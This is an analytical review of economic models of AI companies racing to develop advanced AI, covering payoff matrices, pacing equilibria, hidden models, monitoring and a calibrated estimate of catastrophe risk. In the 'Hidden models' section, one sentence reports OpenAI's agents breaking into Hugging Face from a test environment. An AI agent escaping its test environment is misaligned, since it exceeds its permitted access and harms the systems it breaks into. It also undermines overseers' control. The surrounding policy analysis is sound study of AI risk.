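### When care is a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when companies would want to escape such a race. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, describe a company that must choose whether to develop responsibly without knowing what its competitor will do. It will do so if

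p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Here p is the chance that the competitor is responsible. The company gets a if both are responsible, b if only it is, c if only the competitor is, and d if neither is. The companies have a collective action problem if neither chooses to be responsible even though both prefer a to d.

Under the formula, cooperation becomes more likely if p, a or b rises, or if c or d falls. In the 80 per cent version of the two-firm example, a is 47.5, b is 17, c is 68 and d is 37.5, so the left side is 20.5 lower than the right whatever p is. Trust alone therefore can't make the firms cooperate, and the payoffs have to change. Askell and her co-authors add that one-off games like this make cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that meet repeatedly can build trust and retaliate.

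A collective action problem between companies can be good for everyone else. In a price war, every seller would prefer high prices, but customers benefit from the lower ones. Racing is different when it pushes safety below the level that both the companies and society would choose.

Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs too costly to sell. This gives some support to Hanson's case for relying on existing institutions. But Askell and colleagues think the same pressures are weaker in AI, where harm is harder to measure and often falls on outsiders.

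Competition can even increase spending on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead firms to prevent many types of accident. For example, a coding assistant that deletes its users' files will lose customers. But the paper also argues that firms neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports fit the race models, but they don't show how much testing the companies would have done without rivals.

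### Racing when success has negative expected value

Winning is always worth something in the two-firm example, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that firms may race even when winning isn't worth anything. Each firm in the paper's model divides scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of "doom" when AGI arrives, but delays its arrival.

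When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share of the total on speed. Going faster only gets a lone firm to AGI sooner, while a firm with rivals also becomes more likely to build it first. A firm with rivals benefits from its own safety spending only if it builds AGI first. With ten equal firms, the outcome depends on a rival's safety spending nine times in ten. AGI therefore arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

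Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the risk is so high that AGI has negative expected value even for the firm that builds it. Firms then expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

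A numerical example (not theirs) shows how this can happen. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, doom is worth −60 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 70 per cent. A firm certain to win the race expects 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12. If three equal firms race, each has a one-in-three chance of winning and expects 10 − 42 = −32. A firm that drops out while the others continue expects −42 if the chance of doom stays the same. All three would be better off if nobody raced, but none gains by being the only one to drop out unless that cuts the chance of doom below about 53 per cent.

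According to Bueno de Mesquita, the pressure to match less careful rivals may explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. A rule that binds every firm would remove that pressure. But such rules can also protect established firms, so the leaders' support for regulation doesn't show which motive they have.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom if the market is below the critical size, because firms use the extra resources to make AGI safer, but it raises the risk in larger markets, where firms make AGI more dangerous.

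The change of direction probably occurs because each firm has less effect on when AGI arrives if every firm has more resources, since AGI will then arrive soon anyway. If AGI has positive expected value, a firm wants it sooner, but this motive for speed weakens and more of the extra resources can go to safety. If AGI has negative expected value, the motive that weakens is the firm's wish to delay it, and the wish to beat rivals outweighs it.

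A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk of doom in a crowded industry but increase it in one with few firms. It would delay AGI in both. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. However, with fewer competitors, the remaining firms would have more power over prices.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find two other policies that can improve welfare in some circumstances. One is to help firms make credible commitments to go slower and invest more in safety, because rivals who believe them should slow down too. That wouldn't work in the two-firm example at 80 per cent, where a firm facing a careful rival gains most from hurrying. The results probably differ because firms in the larger model can adjust their speed by degrees, and a firm with slower rivals needs less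 speed to keep up.

The other policy is a government AI project that puts safety first. Adding a competitor would normally make the race more dangerous, but this one might win in place of a less careful firm. Private firms would also have less to fear from losing to it, so they could be more cautious. The project would need a real chance of winning to have either effect.

### What a lead is worth when progress is gradual

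Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the first firm to reach AGI wins an enormous prize. If progress is gradual, the first firm gets only a temporary lead, and the prize is what it can earn from that lead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on the size of this prize. In its model, two firms each decide whether to release a product now or test it first and release it later. If only one releases now and its product proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market after its rival enters. Otherwise they split the market equally.

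Suppose a product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs the firm 1 before it withdraws the product. Releasing now has an expected payoff of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. If tests catch every fault, the two firms together do best by waiting. But when both periods count equally, releasing first also brings an expected gain of

(chance that both products are safe) × (k − 1/2).

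This gain is business stealing, so it adds nothing to the firms' joint profit. If the two products are similar, with a correlation of 0.8 between their risks, the chance that both are safe is about 40 per cent. The outcome then depends on k:

- above 75 per cent, both firms release early;
- between 62.5 and 75 per cent, they both release early or both wait, depending on what each expects of the other;
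- below 62.5 per cent, both wait.

In the middle range, each firm waits if it trusts the other to wait. If it expects the other to release, it releases too, because the two would share the early loss. The similarity of the products also matters, because if their risks were independent, the firms would be certain to release early only if k were above 99 per cent.

When the advantage of releasing first is small, firms may also release early less often than would maximise their joint profit. If tests miss some faults and the products are similar, each firm may wait for the other to release first and learn from its mistakes. Society may prefer this delay if an unsafe product could do great harm. Choi and colleagues find that when the advantage is large, competition can lead firms to release too early for society, even if liability has aligned their joint interests with society's.

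Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early lead in AI may last. Users provide data that improves the product, a developer can use its best model to build the next one, and customers find it costly to change supplier. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first in AI may bring little or no advantage. They note that followers can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until regulations are clearer.

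Recent leading models have held first place for a median of only seven weeks. Suppose hurrying gives a firm in the two-firm example the whole market for seven weeks and half of it for the rest of the year. The firm gets 56.7 per cent of the year's business, just above the break-even point, so it hurries. If hurrying gives it only 80 per cent of the market during those seven weeks, its share for the year is 54 per cent and it stays careful. But if it also keeps 53 per cent of the market for the rest of the year, instead of half, it does better by hurrying. A short lead can therefore start a race if a few customers stay afterwards.

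Gradual progress may also reduce the danger that each early release adds. If hurrying adds one percentage point of risk instead of ten, the break-even point falls from 56 to 50.5 per cent, so an even smaller advantage is enough to make hurrying worthwhile. The race stops only if the value of a lead falls faster than the extra danger does.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader's safety, Δ/e, leads to a similar conclusion. When several firms stay close together, Δ is small, which makes the leader less careful. But losing matters less to a firm that can catch up in a few weeks, so e is smaller too. The leader becomes more careful only if e shrinks by a larger proportion than Δ.

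Firms act on what they think a lead is worth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the leaders of AI companies should be treated as basically rational people who believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's fate. A firm with that belief will act as if hurrying wins 80 per cent of the time, even if the true figure in its market is closer to 55. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that supporters of racing overestimate its private benefits and underestimate its risks. They write mainly about powerful nations, but if they are also right about companies, firms are racing partly because of a shared mistake that better information could correct. If AI systems that do AI research soon turn a lead of weeks into a lasting one, the companies are right about the value of winning, and better information won't stop them from racing.

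## When rivals can watch each other and slow down

In most of the races described so far, each firm chooses its level of care once and then waits to see who wins, but companies that improve their models every few weeks can change speed at any time. They can also respond to each other's releases, so a firm that rushes ahead may only provoke its rival into doing the same. If both firms expect that response, they may go slower without a government making them.

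### A model of racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh study this possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing as fast as possible). A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past progress. If time is in years, a year of racing adds 1 and a year at half speed adds 0.5.

The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can change. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a shared hazard, which may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. The less capable firm adds nothing to the danger. If the more capable firm pauses above the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up.

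Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(α × A_i − β × A_j).

A_i is the firm's own capability and A_j is its rival's. α is the rate at which the firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. The exponential form means each extra unit of capability changes profit by the same proportion. Since α is larger than β, profits grow at the rate α − β when both firms race. Development costs nothing in the model.

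Suppose α is 0.15 and β is 0.10 (invented values, used throughout this section). If one firm races while the other pauses, the racing firm's profit grows at 15 per cent a year and the pausing firm's shrinks at 10 per cent. If both race, each firm's profit grows at 5 per cent.

### When both firms would rather pace

Pacing means that both firms advance at speed g, exactly as fast as the threshold. Suppose they start level with each other and with the threshold, and that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above it. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but each firm discounts the future at a rate r and may lose everything at the rate λ. Per unit of current profit, racing is worth

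1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

If both pace, there is no disaster, but profits grow only at g(α − β). Pacing is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. With α − β at 0.05 and g at 0.6, it is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 per cent a year, so both firms earn more by pacing if the hazard from racing is above 2 per cent a year. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

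### When each firm will actually slow down

Below 2 per cent, no agreement to pace can last. A firm that races from the threshold is never behind, so it sets the level of danger itself and earns at least the racing value whatever its rival does. If the racing value is higher than the pacing value, the firm will leave any agreement to pace.

Above 2 per cent, pacing can be an equilibrium. A firm that speeds up gains no lead, because its rival sees this and speeds up too, and both firms then get the lower racing value.

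But racing can also be an equilibrium. If a leader's rival always races, slowing down lowers the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α but lets it avoid the hazard λ for as long as its lead lasts. The leader therefore slows down only if λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.4 × 0.15, or 6 per cent a year. This cutoff is higher than 2 per cent because the leader gives up its own growth without getting any restraint from its rival.

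The table shows the three regions when r is 20 per cent. The values are in years of current profit.

| Hazard while racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 6.25 | 5.88 | Racing only |
| 4% a year | 5.26 | 5.88 | Racing or pacing |
| 7% a year | 4.55 | 5.88 | Pacing only |

Between 2 and 6 per cent, the firms can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to leave. At 4 per cent, pacing would make each about 12 per cent better off, but neither can achieve that gain by slowing down alone. This is a market failure even if only the firms' interests count. It is also a failure of expectations, because the firms could escape the race without any change in the technology or the profits.

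The label "pacing only" is slightly too strong. Fudenberg and Koh prove that above the upper cutoff, a plan to race in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would abandon it. Two firms that are exactly level have no such reason to slow down, because if one slows while the other races on, the other takes the lead and the danger is unchanged.

Trying to slow down may not cost a leader much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader on the threshold earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing. If it paces until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, it earns 0.3396, or 1.5 per cent less. If the rival also paces, their formulas give the leader about 0.370. On these figures, the leader should try slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to reciprocate.

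An agreement that would have worked early can fail once both firms are above the threshold, because they then have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain exposed to the hazard while their profits stand still. At a hazard of 4 per cent, a pause is worth it only if safety can catch up within about 1.9 years. If it would take longer, both firms prefer to race, even though each knows the other would cooperate.

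Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. Raising g from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the two cutoffs to 1 and 3 per cent, so a hazard of 4 per cent would now be in the pacing-only region. Patience also helps if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms care more about the later, more dangerous part of a race.

### Why the firms' preferred pace may be too fast

In this model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, so the pacing condition describes what is best for the industry. At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, both firms prefer racing, so there is no coordination failure between them, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years is 9.5 per cent.

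The firms accept this risk for a fairly small gain. Racing gives each of them an extra 0.37 years of current profit, or about 0.74 years for the two together. If a disaster would also cost outsiders an amount K, the outsiders' expected loss from perpetual racing is 4.8 per cent of K, discounted at the firms' own rate of 20 per cent. This exceeds the firms' combined gain once K is more than about 15 times one firm's annual profit, or roughly $150 billion if each firm earns $10 billion a year. Most estimates of what a catastrophe would cost are far higher.

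Firms that fully trust each other could therefore choose a pace much too fast for everyone else, unless customers gain enough from the extra speed to make up for it.

### Threats, and what one firm's pause can do

The strategies described so far depend only on where the two firms and the safety threshold are now. Firms could also punish past behaviour. Under a "grim trigger", both firms pace until either one departs from pacing, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. With the exponential profit function, that is the same 2 per cent condition as before, so the threat doesn't make permanent pacing possible at any lower hazard. But it also works for a much wider range of profit functions.

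Punishment can't sustain pacing when the hazard is low. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, they race forever in every equilibrium that starts with them level at the threshold.

Threats can also support cooperation that is less safe than pacing. When α is larger than r + λ, and the hazard is in the range where racing and pacing are both equilibria, Fudenberg and Koh construct an arrangement in which the firms take turns at risky development and both do better than they would by pacing. Each firm tolerates its rival's turn because its own will be very profitable. An observer who sees two companies cooperating smoothly therefore cannot conclude that they are cooperating on safety.

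One firm's pause can protect both firms because a disaster would ruin both. Suppose the firms are level at the threshold and one pauses. The other now controls the danger alone, and it has a reason to be careful because it also wants to survive. Its care protects the firm that paused, which can therefore secure a minimum payoff without any agreement. Fudenberg and Koh work backwards from later dates to earlier ones, using each firm's minimum payoff to raise the other's.

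A very dangerous path would leave the firms with less than these guarantees, so it cannot be an equilibrium. If r is larger than α and g is above one half, this puts an upper bound on the chance of disaster by any given date in every equilibrium that starts from a tie at the threshold. The bound may not be much lower than the risk from racing all the way.

### Hidden models

All of this assumes that firms see each other's progress immediately. To allow for unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay of length L between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn about the model only when the firm deploys it.

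A firm can then break a pacing agreement and race for L years before anyone notices. By the time its rival responds, the cheating firm is ahead by L × (1 − g). The rival can race too, but no firm can go faster than speed 1, so the rival never closes the gap. A longer delay makes this permanent lead larger and cheating more tempting.

The delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard. With the values used above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 3.9 years at a hazard of 4 per cent, so a lag of a few months would do little harm. At 2.2 per cent, the maximum is only 3.6 months. The firms can keep pacing despite any delay if the hazard is above 6 per cent, but pacing fails with any delay if it is below 2 per cent. Hidden models therefore matter most when pacing is only slightly better for the firms than racing.

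Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An outside evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR, could let rivals learn of that progress sooner, without the company having to release anything. This would help only if rivals believed the evaluator and learned of a breach soon enough to respond.

In the model, a lead is permanent. This probably makes cheating look too attractive, because real followers can copy the leader and catch up within months. Undeployed AI systems are also harmless in the model, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. If internal systems are dangerous, a secret race puts outsiders at risk before rivals know it has begun.

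### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a harder decision, in which a firm that stops can never restart. In the model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so the danger ends when the last firm stops. Each firm compares the proportional gain in profit from developing the technology a little further with the hazard of doing so.

Even with perfect information, rivalry can lead firms to stop at a much higher technology level. In one example, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology, and the hazard rises as the technology advances. If the two firms always split the market equally, they stop at a technology level of about 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3. If market shares respond moderately to technology, they can continue to about 3.5, where the hazard is 0.8.

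The two firms don't go beyond that level, because each can see the other stop. A firm left alone in the race at that point would rather stop than continue. Its rival knows this and can stop first without fear of being left behind. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms.

Slow detection can remove this reassurance. If rivals take too long to notice that the first firm has stopped, that firm falls behind while the danger continues. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is eventually certain. With faster detection, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, although each would prefer to stop second.

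Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a setting where two rational firms would both prefer to stop immediately, but each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that races whatever happens. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

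Better monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust. If a firm will learn quickly that its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for that news, so it may wait instead of stopping first. When both firms wait, the equilibrium in which they stop early disappears, though it returns once detection is fast enough. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none, which is a reason to be cautious about evaluators who report slowly or incompletely.

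### Information about capabilities

Armstrong and his co-authors found that a race can become more dangerous when everyone's capabilities are public. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. In its model, two countries each choose a safety level once, and the chance of winning depends on the difference in their performance multiplied by a decisiveness parameter, m. The better performer always wins when m is very large, but luck matters more when m is small.

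When countries' capabilities are made public, those that turn out to be far apart compete less, but those that turn out to be close cut safety to get ahead. In the paper's main numerical example, with high enmity, public information is safer until m reaches 6 and more dangerous after that. At m = 6, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

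Secrecy can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how American officials in the late 1950s wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and quickly built more of their own. When they discovered the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

The disagreement with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is mostly about how information about rivals affects behavior. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, countries cannot react after choosing, so learning that a rival is close only makes them more desperate. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react, so information lets them catch a rival that cheats. Gradual progress makes this second model more realistic for AI companies, and short leads probably make m smaller. But the threat of later retaliation does little to deter a company that believes the next few months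 will decide everything.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find the same dependence on the length of the race in *To regulate or not*. Their players imitate strategies that have done well, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The strategies are to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe until the other player is unsafe. An unsafe player develops s times as fast but loses all its gains with probability p.

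In a short race for one big prize, suppose unsafe players are s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. Everyone is better off safe if p > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe player also takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safe behaviour spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s), a stricter condition. If s is 1.5, everyone would be better off safe when p is between 33 and 78 per cent, but safe behaviour does not spread. Below 33 per cent, a rule requiring safety would make the players worse off than if they all took the risk.

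Adding players who reciprocate doesn't change these limits, because a short race ends before retaliation matters. In a long race with rewards at every step, safe and reciprocating players usually take over. Reciprocators do better than players who are always safe when outsiders rarely detect unsafe behaviour, and worse when detection is common. This supports the idea that gradual progress helps firms restrain one another, but Han and colleagues measure welfare by the players' payoffs, so their model has the same limitation as the others.

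### Laggards and safer technology

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower's race to catch up is harmless because only the leader creates danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), either of two competing countries can cause a disaster. Both gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. If the countries are very hostile to each other and the one behind is still fairly capable, it takes risks that it would avoid if it caught up. If they are less hostile, or the one behind is too weak to have much chance, it waits, and the danger rises when the race becomes close.

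Some experimental evidence also suggests that competitors who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. People playing a simplified game may behave differently from companies with boards and lawyers. Still, if trailing developers do take more risks, a pacing agreement among the leaders would not address part of the danger.

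*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because a side that cheats loses what it receives from the other.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In their example with low enmity, both countries deploy the most powerful version available to them if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the country that is behind can hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader can too. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make the whole race more dangerous.

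This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety progress favours pacing, because the two results are about different kinds of progress. A higher g lets firms advance faster without crossing the threshold, so they give up less by pacing. Firms gain more by racing when λ is lower, because being above the threshold is less dangerous. In the example with α at 0.15, cutting the hazard from 7 to 1 per cent a year would lead two firms that were pacing safely to race, raising the chance of disaster within ten years from zero to 9.5 per cent.

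## How far competition speeds up development in a calibrated model

The models described so far show why competing firms might develop AI too fast, but they give little indication of how much too fast. Gan calculates the excess for one detailed scenario. He also examines how much of it comes from competition for commercial leadership, and how much from each firm ignoring the danger it creates for its rivals.

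### The value of a month

Gan's scenario covers the transition from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each firm develops its own models and divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and each firm chooses a share for capability research that it keeps throughout.

At a research share of 50 per cent, the transition takes 18 months. Halving the share delays the end only to month 22. This is partly because quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace, and partly because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower firm has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage.

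Keeping a capable model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts all later hazard by about 64 per cent.

The value of a month, V, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from arriving one month later, which equals the reduction from extra safety knowledge minus the increase from longer exposure. If V is 1 per cent, another month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. In Gan's baseline, V falls as firms slow down, so they keep slowing until another month is worth no more to them than what they lose by waiting.

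### When a firm stops slowing down

A firm's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Π × p + B).

As in the joint payoff, H is the industry's cumulative hazard, r is the discount rate, Π is the prize for leadership and B is a firm's worth without it. T is now the firm's own arrival date, and p is its chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies the firm's odds against that rival by e^κ, so speed doesn't affect who wins if κ is zero, and the first to arrive almost always wins if κ is very large.

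Suppose N firms are level and one of them delays by a month. Only one of the N is slowing down, so the industry's hazard falls by V/N. The firm loses r through discounting. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of its payoff, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The firm stops slowing down when the gain equals the loss. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

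V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the firms delay together. Hazard falls by the full V, and nobody's chance of winning changes. The industry optimum is therefore where

V = r.

Gan's baseline has three firms, with r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. Arriving a month late lowers a firm's chance of the prize from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent. This reduces its payoff by about 2.5 per cent, and discounting reduces it by another 0.25. But the firm counts only a third of the hazard it removes, so V must be three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent, before the delay is worthwhile. Gan divides this into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the shared hazard and 7.5 for the contest. Under a common rule, the delay is worthwhile once V reaches 0.25 per cent.

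### What the calibration gives

| Case | Research share | Length of transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two firms racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five firms racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt. The transition still finishes because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which makes it about 2,900 times larger after 69 months. By then, 0.06 per cent of it is more than three times the computing power a racing firm uses for research at the start. Nobody knows whether firms would keep adding computing power at that rate for almost six years while using so little of it for research.

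The case with a 12-month limit on delay is more realistic for a country with foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. In the model, a rule shared by all the firms that delays the transition by no more than a year, from 18 months to 30, still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

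Firms race harder when there are more of them, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates. The V at which a firm stops slowing down is 5.0 per cent with two firms, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. When there are four or five firms, they put everything except the fixed safety share into research.

These figures assume that adding a firm doesn't add danger if everyone's research share stays the same. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each firm adds its own fixed danger. The required V then peaks at three firms and falls back to about 7.5 per cent with five, the same as with two. Individual firms may therefore slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms meant more danger, though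 firms in their model divide a fixed pool of resources, while each firm in Gan's has its own resources.

### How much of the gap the contest explains

Gan separates the two causes of racing by removing them one at a time. One version of the model removes the contest, so the prize no longer depends on speed. Another removes the hazard externality, so each firm counts all the danger its own research adds to the industry.

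| What drives firms to hurry, apart from discounting | V at which they stop slowing | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

When Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap.

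The answers differ because the effects of the two causes multiply. The contest alone would add 2.5 percentage points to the V a firm requires. But a firm that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much V to justify the same loss, so the contest adds 7.5 points. Gan's split of the 8.3 per cent attributes all 7.5 points to the contest, which makes the hazard externality look less important than it is. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 per cent of the gap to the contest.

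Removing either cause therefore achieves most of the reduction in risk. If each firm had to bear all the danger it created for its rivals, the risk would fall by 42 points even though the firms still competed.

### If every firm published its research

Both causes disappear if every firm publishes its capability research immediately and in full. All the firms then share the same frontier, so none can get ahead and speed doesn't affect who wins the prize.

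A shared frontier removes the hazard externality. When three firms have separate frontiers, a firm that speeds up gets all the benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the hazard. With a shared frontier, its research brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much, so its benefit also falls to a third. The firm then weighs benefit against hazard in the same proportion as the industry, and research falls to 0.06 per cent, the level under the common rule.

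In practice, firms publish their research later and less completely. If a firm publishes four months late, the head start can still multiply its odds against each rival by up to 1.35. Research that it never publishes gives it a private reason to hurry. Publication also helps foreign firms, an effect Gan leaves out. The AI Futures Project favours total research transparency within an international agreement but finds it less attractive for the United States to adopt alone, unless Chinese companies would steal the research anyway.

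Gan's result also depends on defining catastrophe as loss of control over AI, which leaves out the risk that criminals will use powerful methods once they are published. He also assumes that research affects only speed and danger and costs no money. If it did cost money, each firm would prefer its rivals to pay for it, and the shared frontier could move more slowly than the firms would jointly choose.

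### If one firm slows down alone

If one firm cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three firms. If the firm instead cuts its share to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three firms made the same cut.

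The rivals slow a little because the restrained firm is practically out of the contest, so each has one competitor to beat instead of two. The V they require falls from 8.3 to about 7.5 per cent. With a small cut, they slow down if the prize is more than three times what a firm is worth without it, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's baseline the ratio is exactly three, so a small cut has no effect on them.

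A joint pledge without enforcement wouldn't last in this model. At the agreed pace, another month of delay is worth 0.25 per cent, but a firm acting alone would accept it only if it were worth 8.3 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 leaves each firm free to choose its speed, so Gan expects no slowdown from it.

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about restraint than Gan because firms in their model can see a rival slow down and respond. Firms in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole transition, so they can't reward restraint or punish cheating. Gan's model therefore probably makes a voluntary slowdown look harder than it is, at least while each firm can see what the others are doing.

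### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 per cent risk are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both how fast the transition would be and how hard AI would be to control. He also assumed that racing firms put half their computing power into research, and he set κ at the value that makes them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for competition to lead to an 18-month transition, and what the firms would jointly prefer instead, but it can't show that competition does lead to one.

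Company accounts suggest that 50 per cent is a reasonable share for research and development, though perhaps a little low. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its computing budget into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic used at least 73 per cent of its computing budget for something other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, though that includes free users and internal use. Fitting the model to 75 per cent instead of 50 raises the racing risk only to 79 per cent. But the accounts don't show why firms spend so much on research, and a monopolist might spend as much.

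Nobody has measured κ. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a firm's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 per cent, and a seven-week lead raises it to 36 per cent. This is far from winner-take-all, but it is enough to produce the race. Halving κ cuts the research share under racing to 8 per cent and the risk to 49 per cent. Doubling κ raises the research share to its limit of 95 per cent.

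Gan also had to assume how quickly safety researchers learn. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of outside risk assessments could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan derives the productivity of safety research by treating this reduction as the effect of a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start. If researchers learned a quarter less each month, racing firms would go to the 95 per cent limit and the risk would be 89 per cent. If they learned a quarter more, the risk at an unchanged pace would fall to 63 per cent, but firms would speed up and bring it back up to 66 per cent.

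### Lower risks and shorter transitions

Gan repeats the analysis with a 25 per cent risk at full speed. The common rule then gives a risk of 3.8 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points. The contest explains 69 per cent of the gap if removed first and 20 per cent if removed second, or 44 per cent on average, so the hazard externality is the larger cause. Keeping firms at 50 per cent research now requires a κ of only about 0.01, which means a year's lead raises a firm's chance of the prize from 33 to 36 per cent. The fitted strength of the contest falls by almost nine tenths only because the assumed danger changed.

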